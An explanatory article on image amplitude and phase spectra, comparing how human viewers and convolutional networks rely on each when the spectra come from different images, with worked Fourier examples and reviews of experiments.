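# Amplitude versus phase reliance in neural networks and human vision

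## What are the amplitude and phase of an image?

The Fourier transform expresses a digital image as a sum of waves, which are patterns of light and dark stripes that run across the whole picture, each with its own spacing and direction. Each wave has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is its position, i.e. where the light stripes fall. The amplitudes of all the waves make up the image's amplitude spectrum (also called the "magnitude spectrum"), and the phases make up its phase spectrum. Together the two spectra contain all the information in the image, and the transform is reversible, so a researcher can swap one spectrum with another picture's and turn the result back into an image.

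People recognise such hybrids mostly by their phase, but convolutional neural networks, for years the standard tool for classifying images, may rely more on amplitude. Chen and colleagues argued this in 2021, and Tan, Kawamoto and Kera (2022) built on that argument in *Adversarial amplitude swap towards robust image classifiers*. If the argument is right, it would help to explain why disturbances that hardly affect human recognition can make a network fail.

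### From pixels to waves

Take a grey image of N × N pixels and write x(h, w) for the brightness in row h and column w. Its discrete Fourier transform is

$$F(u,v)=\sum_{h,\,w}x(h,w)\,e^{-2\pi i(uh+vw)/N}.$$

The sum takes in every pixel, and all four indices run from 0 to N − 1. Each pair (u, v) names one wave, which completes u cycles down the image and v cycles across it. To get that wave's coefficient, multiply every pixel by the wave's value at that pixel and add up the products. The complex exponential bundles a cosine and a sine, so F(u, v) is a complex number, which one can picture as a point in a plane. Its distance from the origin is the amplitude, and its angle is the phase:

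$$A(u,v)=\sqrt{\mathrm{Re}[F]^2+\mathrm{Im}[F]^2},\qquad \varphi(u,v)=\mathrm{atan2}(\mathrm{Im}[F],\mathrm{Re}[F]).$$

Tan and colleagues write the phase as the arctangent of Im/Re, a common shorthand. The ratio alone cannot separate a point from the one diametrically opposite, so working code needs the two-argument arctangent (atan2), which takes both signs into account. The inverse transform puts the waves back together:

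$$x(h,w)=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{u,\,v}A(u,v)\,e^{i\varphi(u,v)}\,e^{2\pi i(uh+vw)/N}.$$

For a colour image, the Fourier transform is computed separately for red, green and blue. The coefficient at (0, 0) is the sum of all the pixels, so it represents overall brightness and contains no information about position. Because pixel values are real numbers, the coefficients come in mirrored pairs with equal amplitude and opposite phase, so about half of them are redundant.

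### A swap by hand

Four pixels in a row are enough to show the effect of swapping spectra between two signals. Let a = (3, 1, 0, 0) and b = (0, 1, 0, 2). In one dimension the transform has a single index k, and the coefficients are (4, 3 − i, 2, 3 + i) for a and (3, i, −3, −i) for b.

| Wave k | Amplitude of a | Phase of a | Amplitude of b | Phase of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0° | 3 | 0° |
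| 1 | 3.16 | −18.4° | 1 | 90° |
| 2 | 2 | 0° | 3 | 180° |
| 3 | 3.16 | 18.4° | 1 | −90° |

Combining a's amplitudes with b's phases produces a swapped image, with a as the amplitude donor and b as the phase donor. Its coefficients are (4, 3.16i, −2, −3.16i). At the last pixel, all four waves are at their crests, so the inverse transform gives (4 + 3.16 + 2 + 3.16)/4 ≈ 3.08. At the second pixel, two of them are at their troughs, which gives (4 − 3.16 + 2 − 3.16)/4 ≈ −0.08. The swapped image is about (0.50, −0.08, 0.50, 3.08).

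It peaks at the last pixel, as b does, although every wave has the strength it had in a. The opposite swap, b's amplitudes with a's phases, gives about (1.97, 0.16, 1.03, −0.16) and peaks at the first pixel, like a. Phase did not preserve everything, though, because the first hybrid lacks b's smaller bump at the second pixel.

The −0.08 is a practical problem because no pixel can be darker than black. To show the hybrid to a person or a network, we have to clip the negative values to zero or rescale the whole range. Clipping changes both spectra slightly, so the clipped image has only approximately one picture's amplitude and another's phase.

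### Why phase is about place

Shifting an image sideways, with whatever leaves one edge re-entering at the other, doesn't change any amplitude. Each phase changes by an amount proportional to the wave's frequency, because the same distance covers more of a fine wave's cycle than a coarse wave's. For example, shifting *a* = (3, 1, 0, 0) one pixel to the right gives (0, 3, 1, 0), whose amplitudes are still 4, 3.16, 2 and 3.16. In *The Importance of Phase in Signals*, Oppenheim and Lim (1981) treat this as the simplest reason to think that phase records the location of events such as lines and points.

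It takes more than one wave to make an edge. A square wave, for example, jumps between dark and light, and is the sum of sin(x) + sin(3x)/3 + sin(5x)/5 and so on. Each term rises through zero at x = 0 with a slope of 1, so the first fifty terms together have a slope of 50 there, which is a sharp edge on the scale of the picture. If we keep the same fifty amplitudes but choose the phases at random, the slopes mostly cancel. The total slope anywhere is then typically about √(50/2), or 5, so the waves add up to a gentle ripple with no edge.

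The amplitude spectrum determines an image's autocorrelation, which measures how well the image matches a displaced copy of itself. For each displacement, the autocorrelation is the sum of every pixel multiplied by the pixel that far away. The transform of these sums is the squared amplitude spectrum, which contains no phase. In the worked example, a and the hybrid look nothing alike, but both have the autocorrelation (10, 3, 0, 3).

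### Pairs of pixels, and more than pairs

The same split appears in the statistics of many images. Second-order statistics are the correlations between pairs of pixels across a collection of images. These statistics are called translation invariant, or stationary, if the correlation between two pixels depends only on the displacement between them and not on where they are in the frame. *Natural Image Statistics and Neural Representation* (Simoncelli and Olshausen, 2001) explains that the Fourier waves are then principal components, meaning directions along which the data are uncorrelated, and that the variance along each one is the power spectrum (amplitude squared, averaged over the collection). *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (Ricci, Merger and Goldt, 2026) proves a version of this for images that wrap around at the borders. The covariance between the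 coefficients of two different waves is zero, and the variance of each coefficient is its mean squared amplitude, so these statistics contain no phase information.

Higher-order statistics are dependencies among three or more pixels. An edge is one example, because it requires a whole row of pixels to change together. In translation-invariant data, the phases affect only these higher-order statistics. Ricci and colleagues note that changing the amplitudes alters both the pairwise and the higher-order correlations. A systematic change to one wave's phase can also alter the pairwise correlations, because it generally breaks translation invariance. In their synthetic data, Ricci and colleagues had to add a random number of quarter-turns to the altered phase to preserve the covariance.

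In translation-invariant Gaussian noise, the phases are independent and uniformly distributed around the circle, so the average power spectrum describes the noise's statistics completely. Real photographs are only roughly translation-invariant (the sky tends to be at the top), and their phases are far from independent.

### Why photographs have similar amplitude spectra

In *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties of cortical cells*, Field (1987) disputed the belief, then common in vision research, that natural scenes vary too much for any general description. He used six photographs from around England and Greece, with no buildings or roads in them, and argued that such images share consistent statistical properties. The best-known example is their amplitude spectra. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar brightness, and the correlation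 weakens with distance, so low-frequency waves have the largest amplitudes. Ricci and colleagues give the usual rule that amplitude falls roughly as 1/f, where f is the wave's frequency.

When amplitude falls as 1/f, every doubling of frequency holds about the same energy, because the number of waves with frequencies between f and 2f grows as f² while the energy of each, which is the square of its amplitude, falls as 1/f². Enlarging the picture to twice its size halves the frequency of every wave but doesn't change the shape of the spectrum. We would therefore expect a 1/f spectrum from scenes that contain detail at every scale and are seen from no particular distance.

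Two photographs of quite different things therefore have amplitude spectra of much the same shape, so swapping their amplitudes changes each spectrum only a little. Oppenheim and Lim could even substitute an average amplitude spectrum from unrelated images and keep the picture recognisable. The phases have no such common pattern, so they separate natural images better than amplitudes do. Amplitudes still differ somewhat between images. A picket fence has extra amplitude in one direction and at one spacing, and a close-up of gravel has more fine detail than a foggy field. A classifier could use such differences if its training rewarded it for doing so.

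### Can phase alone determine an image?

Under fairly mild conditions, phase alone determines an image up to overall contrast. Hayes, Lim and Oppenheim (1980) proved this for finite sequences in *Signal Reconstruction from Phase*. Their conditions concern the z-transform of a sequence x, which is the polynomial X(z) = Σ x(n) z⁻ⁿ. Its values on the circle |z| = 1 are the Fourier transform of x. If X has no zeros on that circle and no two zeros that are reciprocals of each other, then every other sequence that meets the same conditions and has the same phase at all frequencies is a positive multiple of x.

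To prove this, let y be another such sequence, and convolve x with y reversed in time. The phases cancel, so the result has a real transform and is therefore symmetric, which means its zeros come in reciprocal pairs. If z₀ is a zero of X, then 1/z₀ must also be a zero of the product X(z)Y(1/z). Under the conditions, 1/z₀ cannot be a zero of X, so it must be a zero of Y(1/z), and Y(z₀) = 0. The same argument with x and y exchanged shows that every zero of Y is a zero of X. The two polynomials therefore have the same zeros and differ only by a constant factor, which must be positive because the phases are equal.

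Reciprocal zeros are excluded because a symmetric component can have zero phase everywhere and so leave no trace in the phase spectrum. In an example from Oppenheim and Lim, a recorded sentence is joined to its own reversal, with a click in between that is strong enough to keep the transform positive. The phase is then zero at every frequency, so a reconstruction from phase alone contains only a click.

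The worked swap is consistent with the theorem because it fixes too few phases for the theorem to apply. The sequence b meets the theorem's conditions, and the hybrid shares all four of b's phases without being a multiple of b. But for a sequence of length N, the theorem requires the phase at N − 1 distinct frequencies strictly between 0 and π. Here that means three, and a four-point transform supplies only one. For an N × N image, Oppenheim and Lim report that a 2N × 2N transform is enough, provided the image's two-dimensional z-transform has no symmetric factors. Swapping uses a transform the same size as the image, which leaves about half of the image's degrees of freedom undetermined, so an image can have one image's phase and another's amplitude.

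With the larger transform, recovery from phase works in practice as well as in theory. One method starts from a guessed amplitude, imposes the known phase, transforms back, sets everything outside the image's frame to zero, takes the amplitude of the result, and repeats. Oppenheim and Lim recovered a 128 × 128 picture this way, and after 50 rounds they could not tell it from the original by eye. They also warned that exact recovery tends to be sensitive to errors in the phase. Hayes and colleagues found conditions for recovery from amplitude too, but few sequences of practical interest satisfy them. These results don't show what a viewer can extract at a glance, and a classifier may make no use of phase even when phase provably contains the picture.

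### Networks, corruptions and adversarial perturbations

A convolutional neural network, or CNN, passes an image through a stack of layers. Each layer slides a set of small filters over its input, and at every position a filter computes a weighted sum of the values beneath it. The layer then applies a simple nonlinear step, such as setting negative results to zero, and some layers also shrink the grid. The last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's output. Training starts from random weights and gradually adjusts them to reduce the error on labelled images. Apart from effects at the borders, a single filter multiplies each wave's Fourier coefficient by a fixed number. Waves of different frequencies can interact only through the nonlinear steps, so any sensitivity a network has to how waves align depends on those steps. This research often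 uses photographs from CIFAR-10, which has 32 × 32 pixel images in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has larger images in a thousand classes.

Common corruptions are the ordinary ways in which pictures go bad. The benchmark CIFAR-10-C applies 15 of them to the CIFAR-10 test images, each at five severities: three kinds of noise, four of blur, four weather and lighting effects (snow, frost, fog, brightness) and four digital ones (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression). ImageNet-C does the same for ImageNet. When Tan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a widely used CNN, on clean CIFAR-10 images, it classified 94.8% of clean test images correctly, 91.2% at the mildest severity and 80.9% at the worst. On ImageNet-C the customary score is the mean corruption error (mCE). For each corruption c, one adds up the network's error rates E over the five severities s and divides by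 the same total for AlexNet, a CNN from 2012. Averaging over the C corruption types gives

$$\mathrm{mCE}=\frac{100}{C}\sum_{c}\frac{\sum_{s}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s}E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. Dividing by AlexNet's error stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the average. For CIFAR-10-C, researchers usually report plain accuracy or error.

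An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make a network misclassify it. The changed image counts as adversarial if the network misclassifies it and its distance from the original is at most a budget ε. Under the most common budget, no pixel may change by more than ε, often 8/255 of the brightness range. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the network's error, then moves every pixel by ε in that direction in a single step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and, after each one, brings the image back within the budget if it has gone outside. Tan and colleagues' ResNet-18 kept 65.6% accuracy against FGSM with a budget of 8/255, but 0.0% against 20 steps of PGD with the same budget.

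### How far a small change can turn a phase

Noise and adversarial perturbations both add something to the image, so in Fourier terms they add a complex number to each coefficient. Let a coefficient have amplitude A and let the addition have size r. The new coefficient lies somewhere on a circle of radius r around the old one. If r is less than A, the origin lies outside that circle, and the largest possible turn comes where a line from the origin just touches it. At the point of contact the line and the radius meet at a right angle, so the sine of the turn is r/A, and

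$$|\Delta\varphi|\le\arcsin(r/A).$$

If r exceeds A, the circle encloses the origin and the phase can end up at any angle. A change of size 1 turns a coefficient of amplitude 100 by at most 0.6° and one of amplitude 2 by at most 30°, but it can give a coefficient of amplitude 0.5 any phase.

Combined with the 1/f spectrum, this means that the weak, high-frequency waves are the ones whose phase is easy to change. As a rough illustration, in an idealised 32 × 32 image with brightness from 0 to 1, a standard deviation of 0.25 and an exact 1/f spectrum, the coarsest waves have an amplitude of about 56, and those with 14 cycles across the frame have an amplitude of about 4. A perturbation that moves every pixel by 8/255 and spreads its energy evenly over all waves adds about 1 to each coefficient. That turns the coarsest waves by at most 1° and the fine ones by at most 14°. If the perturbation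 is instead concentrated on one fine wave, it can add about 20 to that coefficient, which is enough to turn the wave by any angle, but it cannot do this to hundreds of waves at once within the same 8/255 limit.

Blur multiplies the coefficients, whereas noise adds to them. If the blur is symmetric, the multipliers are real numbers, and Hayes and colleagues point out that the tangent of the phase then stays the same. Only the amplitude of each wave changes, unless the multiplier is negative, in which case the wave also shifts by half a cycle.

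## How much does human recognition depend on phase?

People rely heavily on phase to recognize whole photographs. When an image combines the phase of one photograph with the amplitude of another, they usually see the photograph that supplied the phase. They can rarely tell what kind of place a scene shows once its phases are randomized. The amplitude spectrum helps a little in some tasks. The most famous evidence for this reliance on phase is a handful of printed pictures, but later experiments that counted people's answers support a more limited conclusion than those pictures suggest.

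### The swap demonstrations

In *The Importance of Phase in Signals*, Oppenheim and Lim took two images and combined the amplitudes of each with the phases of the other. Each hybrid looked more like the image that supplied its phases. The same was true of sound when they swapped phases between two spoken sentences. Crystallographers, who map the atoms in a crystal by adding up waves, had already seen this effect. In tests going back to Srinivasan's work in 1961, a map that combined the phases of one structure with the amplitudes of an unrelated one had peaks closer to the atoms of the structure that supplied the phases.

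Piotrowski and Campbell published further demonstrations in 1982. In *Human sensitivity to phase perturbations in natural images*, Thomson, Foster and Summers (2000) cite these and Oppenheim and Lim's demonstrations as evidence that phase conveys most of what distinguishes one scene from another. They also report that natural images were still recognisable after Piotrowski and Campbell rounded the phases to a few permitted values.

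Piotrowski and Campbell, like Oppenheim and Lim, relied on readers comparing printed images. Loschky and Larson (2008), in *Localized information is necessary for scene categorization, including the Natural/Man-made distinction*, class Piotrowski and Campbell's work as an informal test of models of vision. Neither pair measured a phase-following rate, so their work doesn't show how often people would name the image that supplied the phase, or for which images they wouldn't.

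A simpler demonstration discards either the amplitudes or the phases. In *Phase in Speech and Pictures*, Oppenheim, Lim and colleagues (1979) set every amplitude of an image to one and kept the phases. The result looked like the original with emphasised edges and some added noise. When they kept the amplitudes and set every phase to zero, all the waves had their crests at the same point, and the image was a small bright region on a dark background.

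Setting the amplitudes to one boosts the fine waves, which are weak in photographs, and so brings out edges, but the 1979 paper considers this an incomplete explanation of the first result. In a steady vowel, for example, the peaks of the amplitude spectrum identify the vowel, so flattening the spectrum removes the vowel's essential features from the phase-only recording. Oppenheim, Lim and colleagues proposed instead that a phase-only signal stays intelligible if its original amplitude spectrum was smooth enough. Most photographs would meet this condition because their amplitudes decline gradually, as 1/f. A picture of a regular weave might not, because most of its energy is in a few waves. *Amplitude swapping*, the documentation of a software package for making swapped images, similarly warns that phase generally dominates, but that amplitude can dominate in textures whose amplitude is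 concentrated in a few places.

Engineers also tried to quantify the importance of phase. Oppenheim and Lim cite Pearlman and Gray's calculation that, for random sequences, a phase needs 1.37 more bits than an amplitude to keep the distortion equal. They also cite Kermisch's analysis of phase-only holograms, in which about 78% of the light in the reconstruction reproduces the object and the rest is degradation. Oppenheim and Lim considered none of these arguments conclusive. Both figures also concern errors in a signal, and a viewer may miss a large error or be confused by a small one.

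### Why amplitude wins in small patches

Whether phase dominates depends on how much of the image each transform covers. In *The relative importance of local phase and local amplitude in patchwise image reconstruction*, Morgan, Ross and Hayes (1991) cut natural images into patches, transformed each patch separately, and combined the amplitudes from one image with the phases from another. The result looked like the image that supplied the phases when the patches were large, as in the earlier demonstrations, but like the one that supplied the amplitudes when the patches were small enough.

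Swapping phases within small patches preserves the layout of the amplitude donor because each patch stays in place. A transform of the whole image records position only in its phases, but a patchwise transform also records it in the grid of patches, down to the size of one patch. Wrong phases can therefore misplace an edge only within its own patch. If a picture 256 pixels wide is divided into patches 8 pixels wide, an edge can end up a few pixels from its proper place. If each patch is a single pixel, its transform is one number, the pixel's brightness, with a phase of zero, so swapping the phases changes nothing and the hybrid is identical to the amplitude donor.

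Morgan and colleagues report that the average brightness of each patch does not fully explain their result. These averages count as amplitude, and they alone would make a coarse mosaic of the amplitude donor. But within a small patch, viewers mostly see texture, and its appearance depends more on the amplitudes than on the phases. Blurring the images beforehand strengthened the effect.

Speech behaves in the same way. Oppenheim, Lim and colleagues found that a whole sentence stays intelligible when only its phase is kept, but that over short stretches of sound, intelligibility depends on amplitude instead. They describe a speech synthesiser that builds its output from brief pulses. The speech was highly intelligible when each pulse had the right amplitudes and zero phase, but listeners understood almost nothing when the pulses had the right phases and flat amplitudes.

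So a swapped photograph doesn't show that the visual system "uses phase" at every scale. The result also doesn't hold equally for every photograph. Thomson and colleagues cite Tadmor and Tolhurst (1993), among others, for the finding that the relative importance of amplitude and phase depends on the image's phase spectrum. This is a good reason to distrust conclusions from one well-chosen pair of pictures and to prefer experiments with many images and viewers.

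### What happens when the phases get noisy

Experimenters can measure how much recognition depends on phase by scrambling it gradually. In *Phase Information and the Recognition of Natural Images*, by Braun, Wichmann and Gegenfurtner (2003), people saw two natural scenes for 100 milliseconds and chose the one that contained an animal. The experimenters had shifted the phase of every wave by a random angle, drawn uniformly from a range that they varied from 0° to ±180°. At ±120°, people still chose correctly 75% of the time, halfway between chance and perfect performance. For this task at least, the result strongly contradicts an older claim by Julesz and Schumer, quoted by Thomson and colleagues, that the slightest scrambling makes an image unrecognisable.

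It helps to work out how much of the original is left at ±120°. Suppose the scrambling adds an angle δ to a wave of amplitude A. Because the amplitudes stay the same, the correlation between the original image and the scrambled one, leaving out overall brightness, is

$$\rho=\frac{\sum A^2\cos\delta}{\sum A^2},\qquad\text{which averages}\quad\frac{\sin\theta}{\theta}$$

when δ is uniform between −θ and θ (in radians). For ±90° this gives 0.64, for ±120° it gives 0.41, and for ±180° it gives zero. A scene scrambled by ±120° is therefore, on average, a copy of the original at 41% of its contrast, plus a cloud of misplaced waves that holds the other 83% of the energy. (The energies add up because 0.41² is about 0.17.)

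People may do worse with scrambled pictures merely because the animal has become fainter, in which case we would learn little about phase itself from the experiment. Braun, Wichmann and Gegenfurtner (2002) leaned towards a similar view in an earlier report, where accuracy closely followed the correlation between the original and the scrambled image. They suggested that phase matters through its effect on local features, and that global phase information does not in itself determine what people see.

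The 2003 experiment tested the contrast explanation more directly. People did slightly better than a simple prediction based on the lost contrast. But when Braun and colleagues measured how accuracy falls with contrast in the same task, they found that people did significantly worse with scrambled scenes than the loss of contrast would predict. Wichmann, Braun and Gegenfurtner reach the same conclusion in the full paper, *Phase noise and the classification of natural images* (2006). They attribute the additional loss to the disruption of edges and object boundaries at different scales. For simple striped patterns, other researchers had explained the effects of phase changes by local contrast alone. Colour improved categorisation of the natural scenes by only 2%.

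The contrast comparison is a good control, though perhaps not a complete one. Lowering the contrast of an intact scene makes the animal fainter but doesn't cover it with misplaced waves, as changing the phases does. Some of the additional loss could come from that clutter, so the result doesn't show that broken edges are the only cause. It is still evidence that recognition depends on phase, because changing the phases causes both the clutter and the broken edges.

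Thomson and colleagues asked viewers to notice scrambling rather than recognise anything. They made composite pictures in which the centre came from one version of an image and blended smoothly into a surround from another version. Both versions had the same amplitudes, so any difference viewers saw at once had to lie in the phases. A natural scene with a fully scrambled centre always looked fuzzy in the middle. Two differently scrambled versions of the same scene merged with no visible boundary, so viewers were insensitive to exact phases once the natural structure had gone. Moderate scrambling, with an average shift of roughly 22°, was obvious in one scene and invisible in another.

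The kurtosis of the image, measured after flattening its amplitude spectrum, best accounted for people's sensitivity. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the pixel values (measured from their mean) divided by the square of their variance, and it is high when a few pixels are much brighter or darker than the rest. Aligned phases produce such pixels at edges, while random phases spread the energy across the image and reduce the kurtosis, measured relative to that of Gaussian noise, to nearly zero. People can therefore see a conspicuous change when the second-order statistics stay exactly the same, because the higher-order statistics differ.

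### Neurons that respond to natural phase

Brain recordings give some idea of where this sensitivity might begin. In the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process visual input, a simple cell responds to light and dark stripes in a particular arrangement. A complex cell also prefers stripes of a certain orientation and spacing, but it responds about equally if light and dark change places. The standard "energy model" of a complex cell adds the squared outputs of two striped filters offset by a quarter of a cycle. The sum is in effect the squared amplitude of one wave in one small patch of the image. If the model were complete, a complex cell would discard phase, the information that dominates whole-image recognition.

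Felsen, Touryan and colleagues (2005), in *Cortical Sensitivity to Visual Features in Natural Scenes*, tested this in anaesthetised cats. They first found out which striped features each cell preferred. Then they paired every patch of a natural image, 12 × 12 pixels in size, with a random patch that had the same overall contrast and contained the preferred features at the same strength. Under the energy model, the two should produce equal responses. To compare them, Felsen and colleagues fitted each cell's firing rate r with

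$$r=r_0+\beta x^2,$$

where x is the strength of the preferred feature in the patch, r₀ is the rate without it and β is the cell's sensitivity. In 14 complex cells, β was clearly higher for natural patches (p < 0.0001). In 14 simple cells there was no reliable difference.

They then tested the amplitude and phase spectra separately. Patches with natural phases and random amplitudes raised the sensitivity of complex cells above the level for random patches (p < 0.02), but patches with natural amplitudes and random phases did not reliably do so (p > 0.15). So complex cells respond more strongly to their preferred stripes when the other waves in the patch line up as they do in real scenes, for instance along the border of an object.

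The second comparison used only six or seven cells per condition, and the cells were mostly different between conditions. A significant result in one small group and a non-significant result in another do not show a significant difference between the groups. The cats were also anaesthetised, so they weren't recognising anything. The recordings make it plausible that sensitivity to aligned phases starts early in the visual system and goes beyond what the energy model allows, but they cannot show how much a person's judgement depends on that sensitivity.

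In *Attention deployment in natural scenes*, Walper, Bendixen and colleagues (2024) asked 20 people in each of three experiments to find a small striped patch on various backgrounds. People responded faster when the background was noise with a scene's amplitude spectrum than when it was the scene itself. Textures that kept the scene's higher-order statistics, but had no recognisable content or layout, slowed people about as much as real scenes. The structure that phase scrambling destroys therefore affects viewers even when they don't need to identify the scene.

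### Can people recognise a scene from amplitude alone?

Loschky and Larson describe a model by Oliva and Torralba that sorted photographs into eight kinds of scene with 86% accuracy from amplitude information alone, where guessing would give 12.5%. Adding information about where in the image the various frequencies occurred raised accuracy only to 92%. *Rapid animal detection in natural scenes* cites another finding by Torralba and Oliva, that 16 numbers summarising an image's power spectrum are enough for about 80% correct animal detection. Amplitudes could therefore give a visual system a useful first impression of a scene.

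Loschky and Larson tested whether people use amplitude to categorise scenes. They showed 160 students photographs from eight categories, four natural (such as coast and forest) and four man-made (such as street and tall building), at one of five levels of phase scrambling. Each photograph appeared for 24 milliseconds, followed by a grey screen and then a category name, and the student answered whether the name fitted. Half the students judged specific categories and half judged only "natural" or "man-made". Loschky and Larson expected the natural/man-made task to be easier from amplitude alone.

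Loschky and Larson scored sensitivity on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With intact pictures, students scored 0.97 on the natural/man-made question and 0.93 on specific categories. With fully scrambled phases, they scored 0.53 and 0.62. Most of the drop occurred by the time the scrambling was about half complete. The natural/man-made question, supposedly the easier one, was harder for fully scrambled pictures because students were strongly biased towards answering "natural". Of the 16 who saw one fully scrambled tall building, 15 called it natural. Loschky and Larson's explanation is that scrambling removes sharp edges, and people take the lack of sharp edges as a sign of nature.

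After heavy scrambling, students could still tell apart two of the 28 possible pairs of categories fairly well in both directions: coast and tall building, and open country and tall building. In both pairs, one scene is mostly horizontal and the other mostly vertical, a difference that the amplitude spectrum records directly.

This probably explains an experiment that had seemed to point the other way. Guyader and colleagues reported in 2004 that a briefly shown picture speeds up categorisation of the next scene by 15 to 18 milliseconds, and that a fully phase-scrambled picture helps as much as an intact one. As Loschky and Larson point out, the categories were beaches and cities, which is almost the same contrast as coast against tall building. The effect may well be real, but the experiment used one of the few pairs for which amplitude is useful, and categorising a scene 15 milliseconds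 faster is also much less than being able to name it.

### Changing the amplitude and keeping the phase

Removing phase shows what amplitude can do by itself. Another test is to keep the phases and change the amplitudes. *Animal detection in natural scenes* (2010) reports two experiments in which people's ability to detect animals was essentially independent of the power spectrum. It also reports that the spectral cue correlates with how easy a picture is to classify. Since people did about as well without the cue, the most likely explanation is that easy pictures tend to have distinctive spectra but are easy for some other reason.

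Rhodes, Ríos and colleagues (2019), in *The role of low-level image features in the affective categorization of rapidly presented scenes*, cite work in which equalising amplitudes across categories made both people and macaques somewhat less accurate. They consider the evidence that amplitude helps to be strongest for faces and for extremely fast decisions. However, a drop in accuracy after equalisation could mean that people were using the amplitudes, or only that a mismatch between an image's phases and its new amplitudes adds noise around the edges.

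Rhodes and colleagues separated these possibilities with a design adapted from Gaspar and Rousselet's 2009 study of animal detection. They used greyscale pictures of mutilation, disgusting things and neutral scenes. One group saw the pictures intact. A second group saw swapped images with amplitudes from another picture in the same category, and a third saw swapped images with amplitudes from the opposite category, e.g. a mutilation picture with a neutral picture's amplitudes. Both kinds of swap damaged the edges about equally, according to a measure of local phase alignment. If people use amplitude to judge the category, they should do worse when the amplitudes come from the opposite category.

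Rhodes and colleagues first showed that a classifier could use amplitudes to tell unpleasant pictures from neutral ones. They summarised each amplitude spectrum as 80 numbers (20 frequencies in four orientations) and used these to train a support vector machine, a standard program for separating two classes. It distinguished mutilation from neutral pictures with 74.95% accuracy and disgust from neutral pictures with 70.36%, where chance is 50%.

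Then 90 people judged pictures as aversive or neutral. Each picture appeared for 33 milliseconds, followed immediately by a patterned mask for 67 milliseconds. Rhodes and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it matched the phase donor. Both kinds of swap hurt performance severely. For mutilation pictures, people scored slightly above chance with same-category amplitudes and at chance with opposite-category ones, but the difference between the two groups was not significant. For disgust pictures, the difference was significant, and people scored below chance with opposite-category amplitudes.

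Rhodes and colleagues conclude that amplitude by itself contributes minimally, though they don't rule out a residual role. The disgust result deserves more attention than that suggests, because scoring below chance means that people's answers systematically matched the amplitude donor. The masks may explain this. Rhodes and colleagues synthesised each mask from the image it masked, preserving many of the image's overall statistics, so features of the amplitude donor may have stayed on screen for three times as long as the picture itself.

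The same participants later rated the same pictures for pleasantness, again shown for 33 milliseconds but without a mask. On a scale from 1 (very unhappy) to 9 (very happy), intact mutilation pictures averaged 2.08. With swapped amplitudes, they averaged 3.64 when the amplitudes came from the same category and 3.79 when they came from the opposite one, which was not a reliable difference. Neutral pictures with opposite-category amplitudes averaged 4.97. So without the mask, ratings followed the picture that supplied the phase, even when the amplitudes came from the opposite category. Having seen the pictures before may have helped participants, but the ratings still make it hard to read the below-chance scores as evidence that people normally judge such scenes by amplitude.

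These experiments support the claim that phase dominates recognition of whole photographs, while amplitude gives weak help that depends on the task. Walper and colleagues report that this help raises classification slightly above chance. Thomson and colleagues attribute a stronger claim to Oppenheim and Lim, that recognition needs no variation in amplitude so long as the phases are adequate. That claim is too strong for regular textures and doesn't cover small patches. A classifier's 75% score from amplitudes also doesn't show that it has an advantage over people, who had only a thirtieth of a second and a mask to contend with. A fair comparison has to give people and networks the same manipulated images, as later experiments do.

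## Which do networks follow when amplitude and phase come from different images?

When one image supplies the amplitude and another the phase, a convolutional network usually names the class of neither. In one count over a large set of swapped images, a standard CNN named the phase image's class 2% of the time, the amplitude image's class 0.1% of the time, and some third class otherwise. This fits poorly with the best-known claim, that CNNs rely on amplitude where people rely on phase. That claim rests on a few striking pictures and a retraining experiment, and neither is good evidence of what an ordinary network does.

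### The revolver and the jigsaw puzzle

In *Amplitude-Phase Recombination* (2021), Chen, Peng and colleagues combined the phase of a photo of a revolver with the amplitude of a photo of a jigsaw puzzle. A CNN classified the combined image as a jigsaw puzzle, although the revolver's outline is still visible.

Chen and colleagues also tested four pairs of small pictures on a CNN trained on CIFAR-10. In two of the pairs, both pictures came from CIFAR-10, and the network classified the originals correctly. After they swapped the amplitudes, the network gave each hybrid the label of the picture that supplied its amplitude. The other two pairs involved SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, which belong to none of CIFAR-10's ten classes. The network confidently gave the house numbers CIFAR-10 labels anyway, and after the swap those labels also matched the source of the amplitude.

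In 2022, Tan and colleagues took the revolver example to indicate that amplitude generally determines a CNN's prediction. Tan, Kawamoto and Kera (2023), in *Exploiting Frequency Spectrum of Adversarial Images for General Robustness*, wrote only that CNNs "sometimes" rely on amplitude, which is the most that one example can support.

Chen and colleagues describe the small pictures as "selected", and neither their main text nor their appendix gives a rate over a whole test set. Selection alone could produce such examples. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, 1,000 per class, so there are 45 million pairs of images from different classes. Suppose that swapped images confused a network so badly that it guessed among the ten classes at random. Each hybrid's label would match its amplitude donor one time in ten, and both hybrids in a pair would do so one time in a hundred. The labels would therefore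 swap with the amplitude in about 450,000 pairs, even though the network made no use of amplitude.

The jigsaw puzzle is also an unusual class. A puzzle can show any picture, including a revolver, so a network has to recognise it by the repeated outlines of its pieces. Amplitude can dominate in such regular patterns even for people. I expect a jigsaw puzzle to be a much stronger amplitude donor than a dog.

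The comparison with human vision is also informal. Chen and colleagues report that people can still recognise the image that supplied the phase, but they describe no test with viewers. In their 2023 paper, Tan and colleagues call CIFAR-10 hybrids of the same kind heavily perturbed and hard for a person to recognise.

### What retrained networks can learn

Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment on all the CIFAR-10 images instead of chosen pictures. They made four versions of each image's amplitude spectrum, one complete and the others with only the low, middle or high frequencies. They did the same with the phase spectrum, then trained a separate ResNet-18 on images rebuilt from each of the 16 combinations. They filled the gaps in both spectra with the number 1, because setting a missing amplitude to zero would also have erased the phase at that frequency.

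The networks did better when the amplitude and phase covered the same band, and Chen and colleagues conclude that a CNN can draw on both spectra. They also report that accuracy varied over a wider range when amplitude was missing than when phase was, and infer from this that a CNN's training relies more on amplitude and neglects phase.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because each cell of the grid represents a different network. A network trained only on images with damaged phase learns from whatever information remains. Its accuracy reflects how much class information those images hold and how easily a ResNet-18 can learn it. A network trained on intact photographs might or might not use that information.

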